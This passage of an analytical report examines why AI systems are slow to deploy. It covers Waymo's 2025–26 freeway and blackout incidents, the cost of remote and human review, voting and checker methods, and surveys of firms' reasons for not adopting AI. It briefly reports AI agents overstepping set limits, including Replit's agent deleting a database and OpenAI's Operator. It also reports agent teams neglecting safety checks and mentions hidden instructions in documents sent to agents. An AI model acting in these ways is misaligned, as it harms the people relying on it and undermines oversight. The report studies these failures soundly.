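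On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind, cars stood still at junctions and blocked traffic, and Waymo suspended the service. The company had prepared for isolated dark signals, but not well enough for hundreds at the same time.

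Driverless cars had the most trouble on freeways in 2026. Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars driving past ramp-closure signs into roadworks. After more than a dozen such incidents, Waymo stopped its freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June, as Miller (2026) reported in *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*. Waymo changed the software and gradually resumed freeway rides from late July.

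On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that on 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways and called them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). The ban will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the faults, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). The company said the construction incidents had caused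 no collisions or injuries.

Whether these failures involved rare inputs depends, as with the insurer's water damage, on how finely one sorts the cases. Roadworks are not rare in California, and Waymo's cars have met them many times. But crews close roads with different arrangements of cones, signs, trucks and people, and each arrangement may occur only once. This would explain why a repair based on the incidents in May didn't prevent the ones in November. Freeway closures may instead be a hard but fairly common case that Waymo had not yet mastered. That would be better news for the company, because it could collect examples and measure its progress.

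The DMV acted on a small number of incidents among several million rides, despite an 82% reduction in injury crashes and the absence of injuries in these incidents. If a car enters a closure where people are working on foot, one failure may kill several of them, so the tolerable error rate is extremely low.

### What remote staff and limited areas cost

Waymo handles many odd scenes by having the car stop or slow down while its remote staff advise the software. The cars made 161,824 stops for remote assistance in California in the third quarter of 2026, according to official data examined in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). That is about 4 stops per 100 rides, or about one every 200 miles.

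This help is cheap on average. There are about 73 stops an hour. If each takes a person five minutes, around six people are busy at any moment, and at $40 an hour the help costs about 13 cents per ride. Even ten times as many staff would cost only about $1.30 per ride, much less than a driver would.

The expensive part of remote help is having enough staff for rare surges in requests. If a power cut made 500 cars request help within 15 minutes, and each request took five minutes, Waymo would need about 167 people to clear them in that time. It can either pay for staff who are idle most of the time or accept that its cars will sometimes block the streets. The amount of help a car needs also depends on the miles it drives, not the fares it earns. The rate of help per mile was the same in the second and third quarters, but the share of miles driven without a passenger rose from 41.1% to 47.9%,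 so Waymo was paying for more help per ride.

Remote staff can help only when the software detects that something is wrong. A car can wait for their advice at a dark traffic light, but if it drives past a closure sign as if the road were open, it sends no request and the staff don't know there is a problem. Agents have the same weakness when they are as confident in their failures as in their successes.

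The other defence is to keep cars away from places where unusual events are likely or mistakes are dangerous. Waymo drove only in mapped areas and, for its first five years of public service, kept passengers off freeways. This may be because a car cannot safely stop in a lane of 65-mile-per-hour traffic and wait for help. Freeways are otherwise easier to drive on, as they have no traffic lights and few pedestrians, and people crash less often on them per mile.

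Restrictions like these reduce ridership. In California, Waymo's weekly rides fell 13%, from a peak of 330,400 in April to about 288,000 in July and August, then rose to about 357,000 in September as freeway access returned. Hubbard links the dip to the freeway pause, though summer demand may also have contributed. Average trips were longer in the third quarter than before the pause, but he thinks this probably has other causes as well, such as airport rides and a larger service area.

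### Tesla's shorter record

A short record without incidents is weak evidence of safety, as Tesla's robotaxis show. In July 2026 the company said that they had driven more than 380,000 miles without a human monitor and with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). By the rule of three, this record is compatible with a rate of almost 8 incidents per million miles. Human drivers in the IIHS study had about 4 crashes per million miles, and a fleet with that rate would have a one-in-five chance of driving 380,000 miles without a crash. Tesla also chose the word "notable" itself, so a reader cannot tell which events it left out.

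Tesla's Robotaxi fleet had driven more than one million miles in total by 3 September, according to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026). Waymo drives that far in California in about three days. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) reports that Tesla's new Cybercab had eight crashes in the two months after its launch. Four of them happened in driverless service at no more than about 5 miles per hour, and the two with injuries involved test drivers, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. The count is weak evidence because nobody can turn it into a crash rate without the Cybercab's mileage. American companies have to report crashes but not miles, and IIHS could calculate rates only for Waymo because Waymo volunteers its mileage.

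Tesla also uses remote staff. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026), by the pseudonymous critic Motorhead, counts five interventions by remote operators in the latest federal crash reports and argues that they cast doubt on the company's claim to full automation. Waymo's cars also get remote help, so the practice alone is weak evidence against that claim. It matters more whether the operators give advice or take over the steering, which requires a fast and dependable connection.

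### How many years the tail explains

Driverless cars were forecast for 2021, but more than five years later they are still missing from most American cities. The long tail of rare inputs is only one possible reason. Early sensors were expensive, and the main one on Google's first cars cost about $75,000. California did not allow Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours until August 2023. Investors also lost patience, as Argo AI's owners did in 2022.

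Waymo's experience in Phoenix helps to separate these causes. Arizona had welcomed driverless cars since 2015, Waymo's parent company had plenty of money, and the price of sensors hardly matters for a few hundred cars. Waymo ran cars there with nobody behind the wheel in late 2017, but it did not open the driverless service to the general public until October 2020. The pandemic accounts for some months of that wait. Waymo probably spent most of the rest finding rare failures and gathering enough evidence that the cars were safe.

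If the cars had handled unusual scenes as well as ordinary ones by 2018, Waymo would still have had to buy cars, build depots and win permits. Its growth from 10,000 to half a million weekly rides took about three and a half years, from 2023 to 2026. The same growth starting in 2018 would have ended in 2021, or in 2023 if more expensive sensors and slower permits had added two years. By this rough estimate, unusual scenes caused three to five years of delay in total.

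The estimate could easily be wrong by a year or two in either direction. It is based on the assumption that customers and cities would have accepted the cars as readily in 2018 as in 2023. It also doesn't include regulators' caution as a separate cause, because regulators would have had much less to worry about if the cars had coped with everything. If officials would have moved slowly anyway, the figure should be lower. The forecasts are also a poor baseline, because companies were using them to attract investors.

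### Is driving a fair model for office software?

Driving is close to a worst case for rare inputs. A car has to act within a fraction of a second, an error can kill, and nobody can undo a crash. By contrast, an agent that handles insurance claims can leave an unusual claim until morning, and if it pays the wrong account, the insurer can often recover the money.

Driverless cars also take longer than office software to start saving money. A robotaxi saves no wages while it has a safety driver, and it needs one until it can deal with nearly everything that happens in its area. Office software saves money from the first easy case it handles. If 4% of the insurer's requests are of new types and the software passes all of them to the staff, the insurer still saves the labour on the other 96%.

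This works only if the software detects which requests are new. Suppose it handles familiar requests as well as the staff do, for $0.50 each instead of $20. Of the 400 new requests in every 10,000, it passes on 360, misses 40 and gets half of those wrong. The insurer saves about $188,000 on labour. If each error costs $100, the 20 errors cost $2,000. If each costs $10,000, they cost $200,000, which is more than the insurer saves. When errors are expensive, the office therefore has the same problem as driverless cars on the freeway, even though its requests are less urgent.

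Offices are in some ways harder for AI than roads. A driverless car's crash is obvious, and federal rules require the company to report it. A wrong answer in an insurer's spreadsheet may go unnoticed for years, so the insurer doesn't collect the examples it would need to fix the fault. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that people in real workplaces may not agree on whether somebody did a task well. Every company also has its own procedures and exceptions, whereas road users share one set of traffic laws. Strangers can also send an office agent documents with hidden instructions, and they will look for the unusual input that works.

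The delays to driverless cars are therefore a poor guide to how long office software as a whole will take. Most office software can start with easy cases and leave rare ones to people, as Klarna's chatbot does. The delays are more relevant to software that takes irreversible actions. Jason Lemkin could restore the database that Replit's agent deleted, but a firm whose agent emails a customer's medical file to a stranger cannot undo the disclosure.

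## Ways to deploy a system that still makes mistakes

An insurer whose AI agent might email a medical file to a stranger can wait for a better agent, or it can arrange the work so that mistakes are rarer or do less harm. According to premise 3, such arrangements take money and time. Some cost only cents per case, but these work against only some kinds of error.

### Passing doubtful cases to people

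With deferral, the system handles the cases in which it has high confidence and passes the rest to people. Suppose an insurer's system makes 100 errors in 1,000 claims, and the insurer pays staff $6,000 to handle the 300 claims with the lowest confidence instead. If those 300 contain 80 of the errors, the system is right on 97.1% of the 700 it keeps. If the system's confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, the 300 contain only about 30 errors, and accuracy on the rest stays at about 90%.

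Current agents are closer to the second case. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 agents on 750 audits of patient records, such as checking whether a patient's kidneys were injured within 48 hours of a scan. Each agent gave a verdict and its confidence as a percentage. Scores for how well this confidence distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones ranged from 56% to 71%, where guessing would give 50%. Claude Opus 5 was right on 75.7% of all cases and on 83.1% of the half in which it was most confident. Passing the other half to people would therefore have caught about 65% of its errors, compared with 50% for a random half.

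Small differences in this ability affect how much people have to review. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but to reach 76%, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's audits and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's.

At an accuracy target of 85%, every agent needed people to review more than 90% of the audits, but this result is largely due to the method. Chatrath and colleagues assumed, but did not measure, that reviewers are right 90% of the time. They also added a safety margin of five points when they set each cutoff, so an 85% target required 90% accuracy in the first half of the data. No agent was that accurate even on its most confident cases, so only full review could reach 90%.

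The best cutoff depends on what an error costs. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, show that a system with accurate confidence should hand over a case when its confidence falls below

1 − (cost of a person's time ÷ cost of an error).

If staff time costs the insurer $20 per claim, leaving a claim to the agent saves money only when the agent is more than 80% likely to be right, assuming an error costs $100. If an error costs $10,000, the cutoff is 99.8%. If staff make mistakes on 2% of claims, the cutoffs fall to 78% and 97.8%. An agent that is right on 83% of its most confident cases could handle many of the claims where an error costs $100, but hardly any where it costs $10,000.

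Models do not apply such a rule by default. GPT-5-mini passed on half of its cases when its accuracy was about 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano did so at 91%. Eight models, tested on many kinds of case, overestimated their accuracy 66% of the time. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then trained a small model to work out the expected cost before deciding. It made the right choice every time when they supplied its accuracy on that kind of case, but only about 84% of the time when they did not. Weighing the costs is therefore easy to teach, but the model still needs a reliable estimate of its accuracy.

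### When the queue for reviewers grows

Deferral works only if somebody is free to take the case, as Waymo found when a power cut sent its remote staff more requests than they could answer. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, model a review team of fixed size. Each case arrives with a risk score, and the firm either lets the AI decide or adds the case to the reviewers' queue. A queued case costs the reviewer's time and also delays every case behind it. The firm should therefore send a case to a person only if

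expected cost of an AI error ≥ cost of the review + cost of the added delay.

The AI's reliability also drifts. At times the system enters a bad state, in which errors do more harm at the same risk score. Wang and Rachev advise firms to send fewer cases to people as the queue grows, and more when the AI becomes less reliable. These rules conflict when the AI is failing and the queue is already long. The second rule holds only if the extra harm from errors outweighs the extra delay.

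Some cases are so risky that the firm's own safety standard requires a person to review them. If these cases arrive faster on average than reviewers can handle them, then whatever cutoff the firm chooses, either the queue grows forever or the firm breaks its standard. To avoid both, it has to hire more reviewers or turn work away.

Wang and Rachev simulated a team that moderates online content. Ten items arrive each minute, and five reviewers can handle 1.2 each, or 6 in total (the paper mistakenly gives 7.5). Under the paper's cost figures, a firm that ignored delay would exceed that capacity, sending reviewers about 6.6 items a minute in normal times and 8 when the AI was in its bad state.

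| Rule for sending cases to people | Average cost | Severe errors |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed cutoff | 58.37 | 40.85% |
| Cutoff responds to the queue | 27.00 | 4.65% |
| Cutoff responds to the queue and to drift | 26.05 | 2.54% |

About 97% of the cost saving comes from responding to the queue alone, although responding to drift as well nearly halves the severe errors. The fixed cutoff is a weak comparison because it left the five reviewers idle nearly all the time, with an average of 0.22 items between them. The model also assumes that reviewers never make mistakes and that the firm knows at once when the AI has become less reliable, which was not true of the hospitals that used Epic's first sepsis model.

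### Running the system several times

A firm can instead run the system three times and take the majority answer, which requires no reviewers. If each run errs on 10% of yes-or-no decisions and the errors are independent, the majority is wrong in 2.8% of cases (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). If the runs always err together, the majority is still wrong in 10% of cases. For the insurer's system, which errs in 5% of cases, two extra runs cost $1 per claim. With independent errors, they would cut the expected cost of an unchecked claim from $500.50 to $74 when an error costs $10,000. Since the extra runs cost so little, the obstacle to this method is that the runs may make the same errors.

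Voting over repeated runs of one model once raised scores on a test of school mathematics by 17.9 percentage points, but the gain shrinks as models improve, according to *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025). *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that repeated votes converge on the answer the model gives most often. Voting therefore helps when the right answers coincide and the wrong ones scatter, but more votes entrench an error when the most common answer is wrong. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) tested models on judgments such as whether evidence supports a claim. Repeated runs of the same model shared nearly all their errors, and a majority vote of three runs reduced the average loss by only 0.001.

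Different models share fewer errors than repeated runs of one model, but they still share many. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The overlap was greater among more accurate models.

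A vote among models can score lower than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) found that a vote of 15 models scored 84.3% on multiple-choice questions about Colombian law, while the best single model scored 90.5%. The pool included models that scored below 60%, so a vote among the strongest few might have done better. Voting also can't help when every model is wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that 67 models all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, so no way of choosing among their answers could score above about 95%.

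Agreement between models may be more useful for deciding which cases to send to people. All 15 models answered 95 of the 305 Colombian questions correctly and all 15 missed only 5, so when they all gave the same answer, they were right at least 95% of the time. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families agreed on a wrong answer to 6 of 198 science questions and none of 530 mathematics problems. The researchers set two of the six aside and traced the other four to conventions or assumptions the models shared. An insurer could let the software settle the claims on which several models agree, but it would still miss errors caused by shared conventions or assumptions.

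### A second model as checker

An AI checker looks for faults in work that already exists. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30, but the systems together found 93. Pooling the systems' findings works better here than voting, because only one system needs to notice a fault.

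If a $1 check caught 71% of errors in the insurer's claims, the cost of a claim where an error would cost $10,000 would fall from $500.50 to about $147, well below the $220 for a person. Litvak did not measure false alarms, but they would have to be very common to cancel this saving, since redoing a correct claim costs only $20. A bigger concern is that real errors may be harder to find than planted ones. All seven errors that no system caught were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. An agent makes the same kind of error if it settles a claim without the surveyor's report and doesn't say so.

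Checkers from different companies can also make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time. With independent errors, a majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time, but it was right only 93.3% of the time. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

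Shared errors also inflate a system's score when another AI model marks its answers. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a marker overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. AI marking is more reliable when the marker has a correct answer to compare with. In the Colombian study, an AI marker given answers written by experts ranked the models much as human experts did. A firm can use this method to test a system on old cases, but not to check its answer on a new claim, because nobody has written the correct answer yet.

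### More agents, less checking

Adding agents to a task can reduce checking. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had Claude models build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Either one agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep average spending to $1,000 per patient or less, but no solution could meet both goals.

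With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the teams' software caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's, by 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most 5 for the two least capable. On a second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, the gap ranged from 3 to 17 points and was smallest for Mythos Preview. A firm therefore cannot predict the gap from how capable the model is.

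Agents in teams mostly kept to their own part of the work. They were less likely to run the finished software on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to try to fix the problem when they did notice. These three behaviours statistically account for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but much less on the news task. Making agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and have the manager write down the safety requirements first.

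The teams' software also saved money by treating fewer patients, so the gap reflects both neglect and a different balance between the two goals. The Claude model that classified the agents' behaviour had information about how each run turned out, which may have biased its classifications. Still, a firm that adds reviewer agents should test whether they improve the finished work.

### How well people catch errors

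People tend to miss things they rarely find. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Reading a claims letter differs from searching an image, so the exact rates may not carry over. But if the pattern holds even roughly, reviewers will catch a smaller share of an AI system's errors as the system improves. Suppose the insurer's system improves from a 5% error rate to 1%, while the share of errors that reviewers catch falls from 90% to 70%. The share of claims that go out with an error then falls only from 0.5% to 0.3%.

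Reviewers also tend to accept wrong suggestions when checking is tiresome. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They corrected fewer of its mistakes if a correction took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites research in which people skipped independent checks more often when they were already mentally busy, which is likely for a reviewer with a long queue. Expertise does not prevent these errors. In a 2023 experiment at Boston Consulting Group, consultants who used GPT-4 on a business problem chosen because the model tended to get it wrong were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who worked without it.

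Some remedies work, but they take time. According to the research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), people rely less on wrong advice if they have to decide before they see it. The insurer would then have to pay $20 for somebody to judge the claim from scratch, which wipes out the saving. Explanations from the AI can make people trust it too much, unless they make checking its answer much easier than doing the task. A firm can also slip known errors into the reviewers' work, as airports do with images of fake weapons in luggage scans. This shows what share of errors the reviewers catch, and means they see errors more often.

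### Limiting what the system can do

The insurer can also reduce the harm from errors that nobody catches, for example by letting the software approve burst-pipe claims of up to $500 but never refuse one. An error then costs at most $500, which raises the tolerable error rate to 5.9%, so the system with a 5% error rate can work unchecked. Each claim costs $25.50 instead of $30. But if only 1,000 claims a year qualify, the insurer saves $4,500 a year, less than the $15,000 it would cost to have staff judge 750 old claims for a proper test. Narrowing a task makes it safer but spreads the set-up cost over fewer cases.

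Such limits are more dependable if ordinary software outside the model enforces them. Replit's agent and OpenAI's Operator both overstepped the limits set for them. A payment system that rejects every unapproved transfer works whatever the model outputs. But fixed rules stop only the kinds of harm that somebody foresaw, and nobody can write "settle the claim fairly" as a simple rule.

Making actions reversible lets people undo some of the remaining mistakes. If the insurer holds each payment for a day, it can cancel any wrong ones that somebody notices in that time.

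In a staged release, a firm first runs the system alongside its staff without acting on the outputs, then uses it for a small share of live cases, and then for more. Suppose the insurer starts with 1% of 10,000 claims, and each error costs $10,000. A 5% error rate would cause about five errors and cost $50,000, compared with 500 errors and $5 million in a full release. The insurer would almost certainly find errors that common in the first 100 claims, but would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10,000. It would also learn little from those claims if customers took a year to complain.

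Each stage needs fresh cases. Chatrath and colleagues chose cutoffs on half of their audits and tested them on the other half. Only 46% of the cutoffs chosen without a safety margin passed at the required confidence, compared with 95% of those chosen with one. They advise firms to retest whenever the agent, its tools or the mix of cases changes. A firm that switches to every new model therefore pays for testing several times a year, though it can reuse its old answers as long as the cases stay similar.

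### Which obstacles the methods relieve

| Method | What it relieves | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral | Rare inputs and other errors that come with low confidence | Confident errors; too few reviewers |
| Repeated runs | Inconsistent answers | Errors common to every run, including those learned from bad data |
| AI checker | Mistakes visible in the output | Missing information; shared blind spots |
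| Human review | Errors that an expert can recognise, including some from bad data | Rare errors; decisions that cannot wait |
| Narrower task | Rare inputs and gaps in the data | Cases outside the limits, which people still handle |
| Fixed rules and reversible actions | The cost of a failure, whatever its cause | Harm that nobody foresaw or noticed in time |
| Staged release | Poor data and distribution shift | Very rare inputs; harm that appears late |

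Premise 3 is therefore true of only some errors. Inconsistent answers are often easy to deal with, because extra runs show which cases need a person. Errors from bad data take more work, since every run and perhaps every model repeats them, and somebody with independent knowledge has to find them. Rare inputs are easy to handle if the system flags them and very hard if it doesn't.

Used together, the methods work best where there is time to check outputs and the firm can see and undo mistakes. Much office work meets these conditions, including most of the insurer's claims. The methods help least where a system has to act at once and a mistake is permanent, as in freeway driving, or where a wrong output looks exactly like a right one and checking it takes as long as doing the work. For those uses, a firm has to wait for a system that makes fewer errors or keep paying people to do the work.

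## What firms say stops them

Many organisations do not use AI at all, so they never reach the stage of choosing a cutoff or hiring reviewers. Surveys of their reasons bear directly on premise 4, that the costs of errors stop or delay deployments. But the results depend heavily on which firms the surveys cover and which answers they offer.

### Answers that firms can choose

Eurostat gives firms eight possible reasons for not using AI: cost, lack of expertise, incompatible equipment, data problems, privacy, legal uncertainty, ethics, and AI not being useful to the business. The US Census Bureau uses a different list. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) analyses a survey that used an almost identical version of the Bureau's list. Nearly 750 American firms took part, and most of the respondents were chief financial officers.

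| Obstacle | Nearest answer in the EU survey | Nearest answers in the American surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable outputs | None | AI is not mature enough; earlier use of AI did not meet expectations |
| Poor data | Lack of suitable data | Lack of required data |
| Rare inputs | None | None |

These surveys can therefore measure only one of the three obstacles, and only roughly. A European manager who fears wrong outputs has to choose another answer, perhaps legal uncertainty if they fear being sued, or "not useful" if the errors would cancel the savings. An American manager with the same fear can choose "not mature enough", but so can one who is waiting for lower prices or better features.

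In an older British survey, firms with no plans to use AI named reliability as a barrier, along with lack of relevance, investment cost, lack of understanding and the risk of scams, according to the Black Country Chamber of Commerce's *Half Of Businesses Have No Plans To Use AI*.

### Two denominators in Europe

In Eurostat's 2025 survey, 70.3% of the EU firms that had considered AI but did not use it cited a lack of expertise, 53.6% cited legal uncertainty, 52.7% cited privacy and only 17.8% cited a lack of usefulness. The percentages are far lower as shares of all firms. Among all medium-sized firms, 10.5% cited a lack of expertise and 6.5% cited data problems, compared with 10.3% and 6.9% of all large firms.

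The two sets of figures are consistent because few firms have considered AI and decided against it. Of the firms that have, 70.3% cite expertise as an obstacle. Medium-sized firms citing expertise make up 10.5% of all medium-sized firms, so about 15% of medium-sized firms have considered AI and decided against it. The rest either use AI or have never considered it. By the same arithmetic, roughly 44% of the medium-sized firms that decided against AI cite data, as do about 47% of the large ones. These are estimates, because the 70.3% covers small firms too. They would put data behind expertise, law and privacy, but still make it a common complaint.

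The larger percentages show what troubles firms that have thought about AI. The smaller ones are more relevant to the spread of AI across the economy, and they suggest that solving every data problem would directly affect about one in fifteen medium-sized or large firms. Fewer than that would start using AI, because firms can give several reasons and some might still lack the expertise once their data was in order.

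### "Not applicable to this business"

The US Census Bureau puts its question to all firms that do not plan to use AI in the next six months, including those that have never considered it. Most of them see no use for it. In the Bureau's first set of detailed AI questions, in the winter of 2023–24, 80.9% said AI was not applicable to their business. The executives whom Baslandze and colleagues studied answered very differently:

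| Reason | Census: firms not planning to use AI, 2023–24 | Executives: firms that did not invest in AI in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Not applicable to the business | 80.9% | 21% |
| Lack of knowledge of what AI can do | 7.3% | 33% |
| Privacy or security | 6.6% | 36% |
| AI not mature enough | 6.1% | 42% |
| Too expensive | 4.1% | 18% |
| Workers lack skills or training | 2.9% | 36% |
| Bias | 2.8% | 14% |
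| Lack of required data | 2.2% | 11% |
| Laws or regulations | 1.2% | 4% |
| AI did not meet expectations | 0.9% | 7% |

Firm size explains much of the difference, because the Census figures count every firm equally, whether it is a nail salon or a bank. John Haltiwanger, an economist who works with the Census Bureau on its AI questions, says in the Richmond Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026) that 90% of American firms have fewer than 20 employees, though they account for only about a fifth of employment. The median firm in the executive survey had 118 employees. Census researchers quoted by Fortune (2024) gave barber shops, nail salons and dry cleaners as examples of businesses that may not yet see a use for AI.

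The two surveys' figures for lack of data are closer when firms that see no application for AI are excluded. Assuming those firms gave no other reason, about 12% of the remaining firms in the Census and 14% in the executive survey cited a lack of data. The executives were still more likely to call AI immature (53%, against 32% in the Census), even though they answered two years later, when AI was much better. Perhaps larger firms had more demanding uses in mind.

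The Census Bureau asked detailed questions again from 17 November 2025 to 8 February 2026, according to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026). This time, about three fifths of the firms without plans to use AI said it was not relevant to them. In North Carolina, where firms' answers to the main questions closely match the national ones, the second most common reason was a lack of knowledge about AI, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*.

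A change in wording may explain part of the fall from 80.9%. The first survey asked about AI "in producing goods or services", and the second about AI in any business function. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes the Bureau's explanation that some respondents "did not see their business as a producer of goods or services". A law firm that used a chatbot for marketing could have answered that AI was not applicable. The share of firms without plans also fell, from 70.6% to 56.2%. Together, the two declines reduced the share of all firms that saw no relevance in AI from about 57% to about a third.

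The Bureau's survey also had a response rate of only around 10%, or some 117,000 businesses, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026). That is enough for precise percentages, but the other 90% might have given different reasons.

Canadian businesses seem to be complaining less about the technology and more about a lack of knowledge and skills. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on expected use of artificial intelligence by businesses in Canada* (2025) reports that the share of businesses calling AI too immature fell from 8.8% to 7.6% in the year to the third quarter of 2025. The share citing a lack of knowledge rose from 9.3% to 11.3%, and the share citing a lack of skilled staff doubled from 2.3% to 4.6%. One year's change in such small percentages is weak evidence of a trend, but it is what one would expect if AI were improving faster than firms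 could learn to use it.

A lack of data was a reason for not using AI at 1.6% of all American firms in 2023–24, about 4.6% of all firms in the executive survey, and 6.5% to 6.9% of all medium-sized and large firms in the EU. The technology's immaturity was a reason at 4.3% of all American firms and about 17% of all firms in the executive survey. The 17% figure is the strongest sign in these surveys that doubts about the technology itself hold back larger firms, though nobody asked the executives what they meant by "mature".

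### Have data problems become more important?

A ranking of complaints does not show whether firms that complain more use AI less. Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026) tested this with Eurostat data in *Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for Britain's Productivity Institute. They compared the share of firms that used AI with the share that named each obstacle, in 350 combinations of country and industry. The data covered 24 industries in 15 EU countries, in each of four years between 2021 and 2025.

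Industries that report one obstacle tend to report others, so the economists combined related obstacles into single scores. They grouped lack of data, lack of expertise, incompatible equipment and lack of usefulness as "mismatch". They put privacy, ethics and legal uncertainty in a second group and kept cost separate. They then compared each industry's use of AI with its scores, after allowing for lasting differences between countries and between industries, and for influences such as staff training, regulation and the age of the workforce.

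The table shows by how many standard deviations the share of firms using at least three kinds of AI changes when an obstacle is one standard deviation more common. An asterisk marks results that are unlikely to be due to chance.

| Obstacle | Average of 2021–2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch, including data | +0.03 | −0.27* |
| Privacy, ethics and law | −0.16* | +0.07 |
| Cost | −0.11* | +0.02 |

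Cette and colleagues suggest that fears about an unfamiliar technology held firms back at first, but that having the people, data and systems to use AI productively mattered more as it spread. This fits the experience of developers who could rent a general model but still had to supply their own facts and test cases.

The result provides little evidence about data specifically. Each of the four mismatch obstacles was significant when the economists entered it alone. When they entered all four together, as separate variables, the link for data was −0.02, with a margin of error several times as large, and none of the other three was clearly different from zero either. The obstacles occur together too often for this method to separate them, so a shortage of skilled people could account for the whole effect.

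The direction of cause is also uncertain. Cette and colleagues note that greater use of AI could create a shortage of experts and so produce more complaints. Complaints also fall automatically, to some extent, as more firms in an industry adopt AI, because only firms without it can name a reason for not using it. This would affect all three groups of obstacles, however, so it cannot explain why the link grew for mismatch and vanished for the others. The results also held when the economists replaced each industry's complaints with the average for other countries.

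### The widely quoted failure rates

Firms that tried AI and gave up should know more about its errors than firms that never tried. Four figures about failed projects appear again and again in articles and sales presentations:

| Figure | Origin | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | Project NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), 2025 | Organisations without a successful task-specific AI tool |
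| 42% | The research firm S&P Global Market Intelligence, 2025 | Companies that abandoned most of their AI projects |
| 80% | RAND, 2024, repeating other people's estimates | AI projects that fail |
| 60% | The consultancy Gartner, forecast of February 2025 | Projects without suitable data that organisations would abandon through 2026 |

The best-known figure comes from an MIT study, which Gizmodo described as finding that a vast majority of corporate AI pilots had failed to produce any material benefit. The researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, collected 153 survey responses at conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed projects. They reported that 60% of organisations had looked into AI tools built for a specific task, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into successful use.

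The 95% thus includes the 40% of organisations that had never looked into such a tool and the 40% that had looked into one but not run a pilot. Of those that did run a pilot, a quarter succeeded. For general chatbots such as ChatGPT, 50% of organisations had run a pilot and 40% had implemented the tool, a success rate of 80%. Success also required users or executives to report a marked and lasting benefit, so a useful tool whose effect nobody had measured could count as a failure. Project NANDA develops technology for networks of AI agents, and its report recommended such systems as the remedy.

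The study is more useful for explaining why pilots stall. Participants rated concern about the quality of outputs as the second-biggest barrier to wider use, after unwillingness to adopt new tools. Some happily used ChatGPT for their own work but called their company's AI tools unreliable. The sample was small and came partly from conferences, so the ranking is only suggestive. But unlike the official surveys, the study let people who had worked with AI cite the quality of its outputs as a barrier, and many did.

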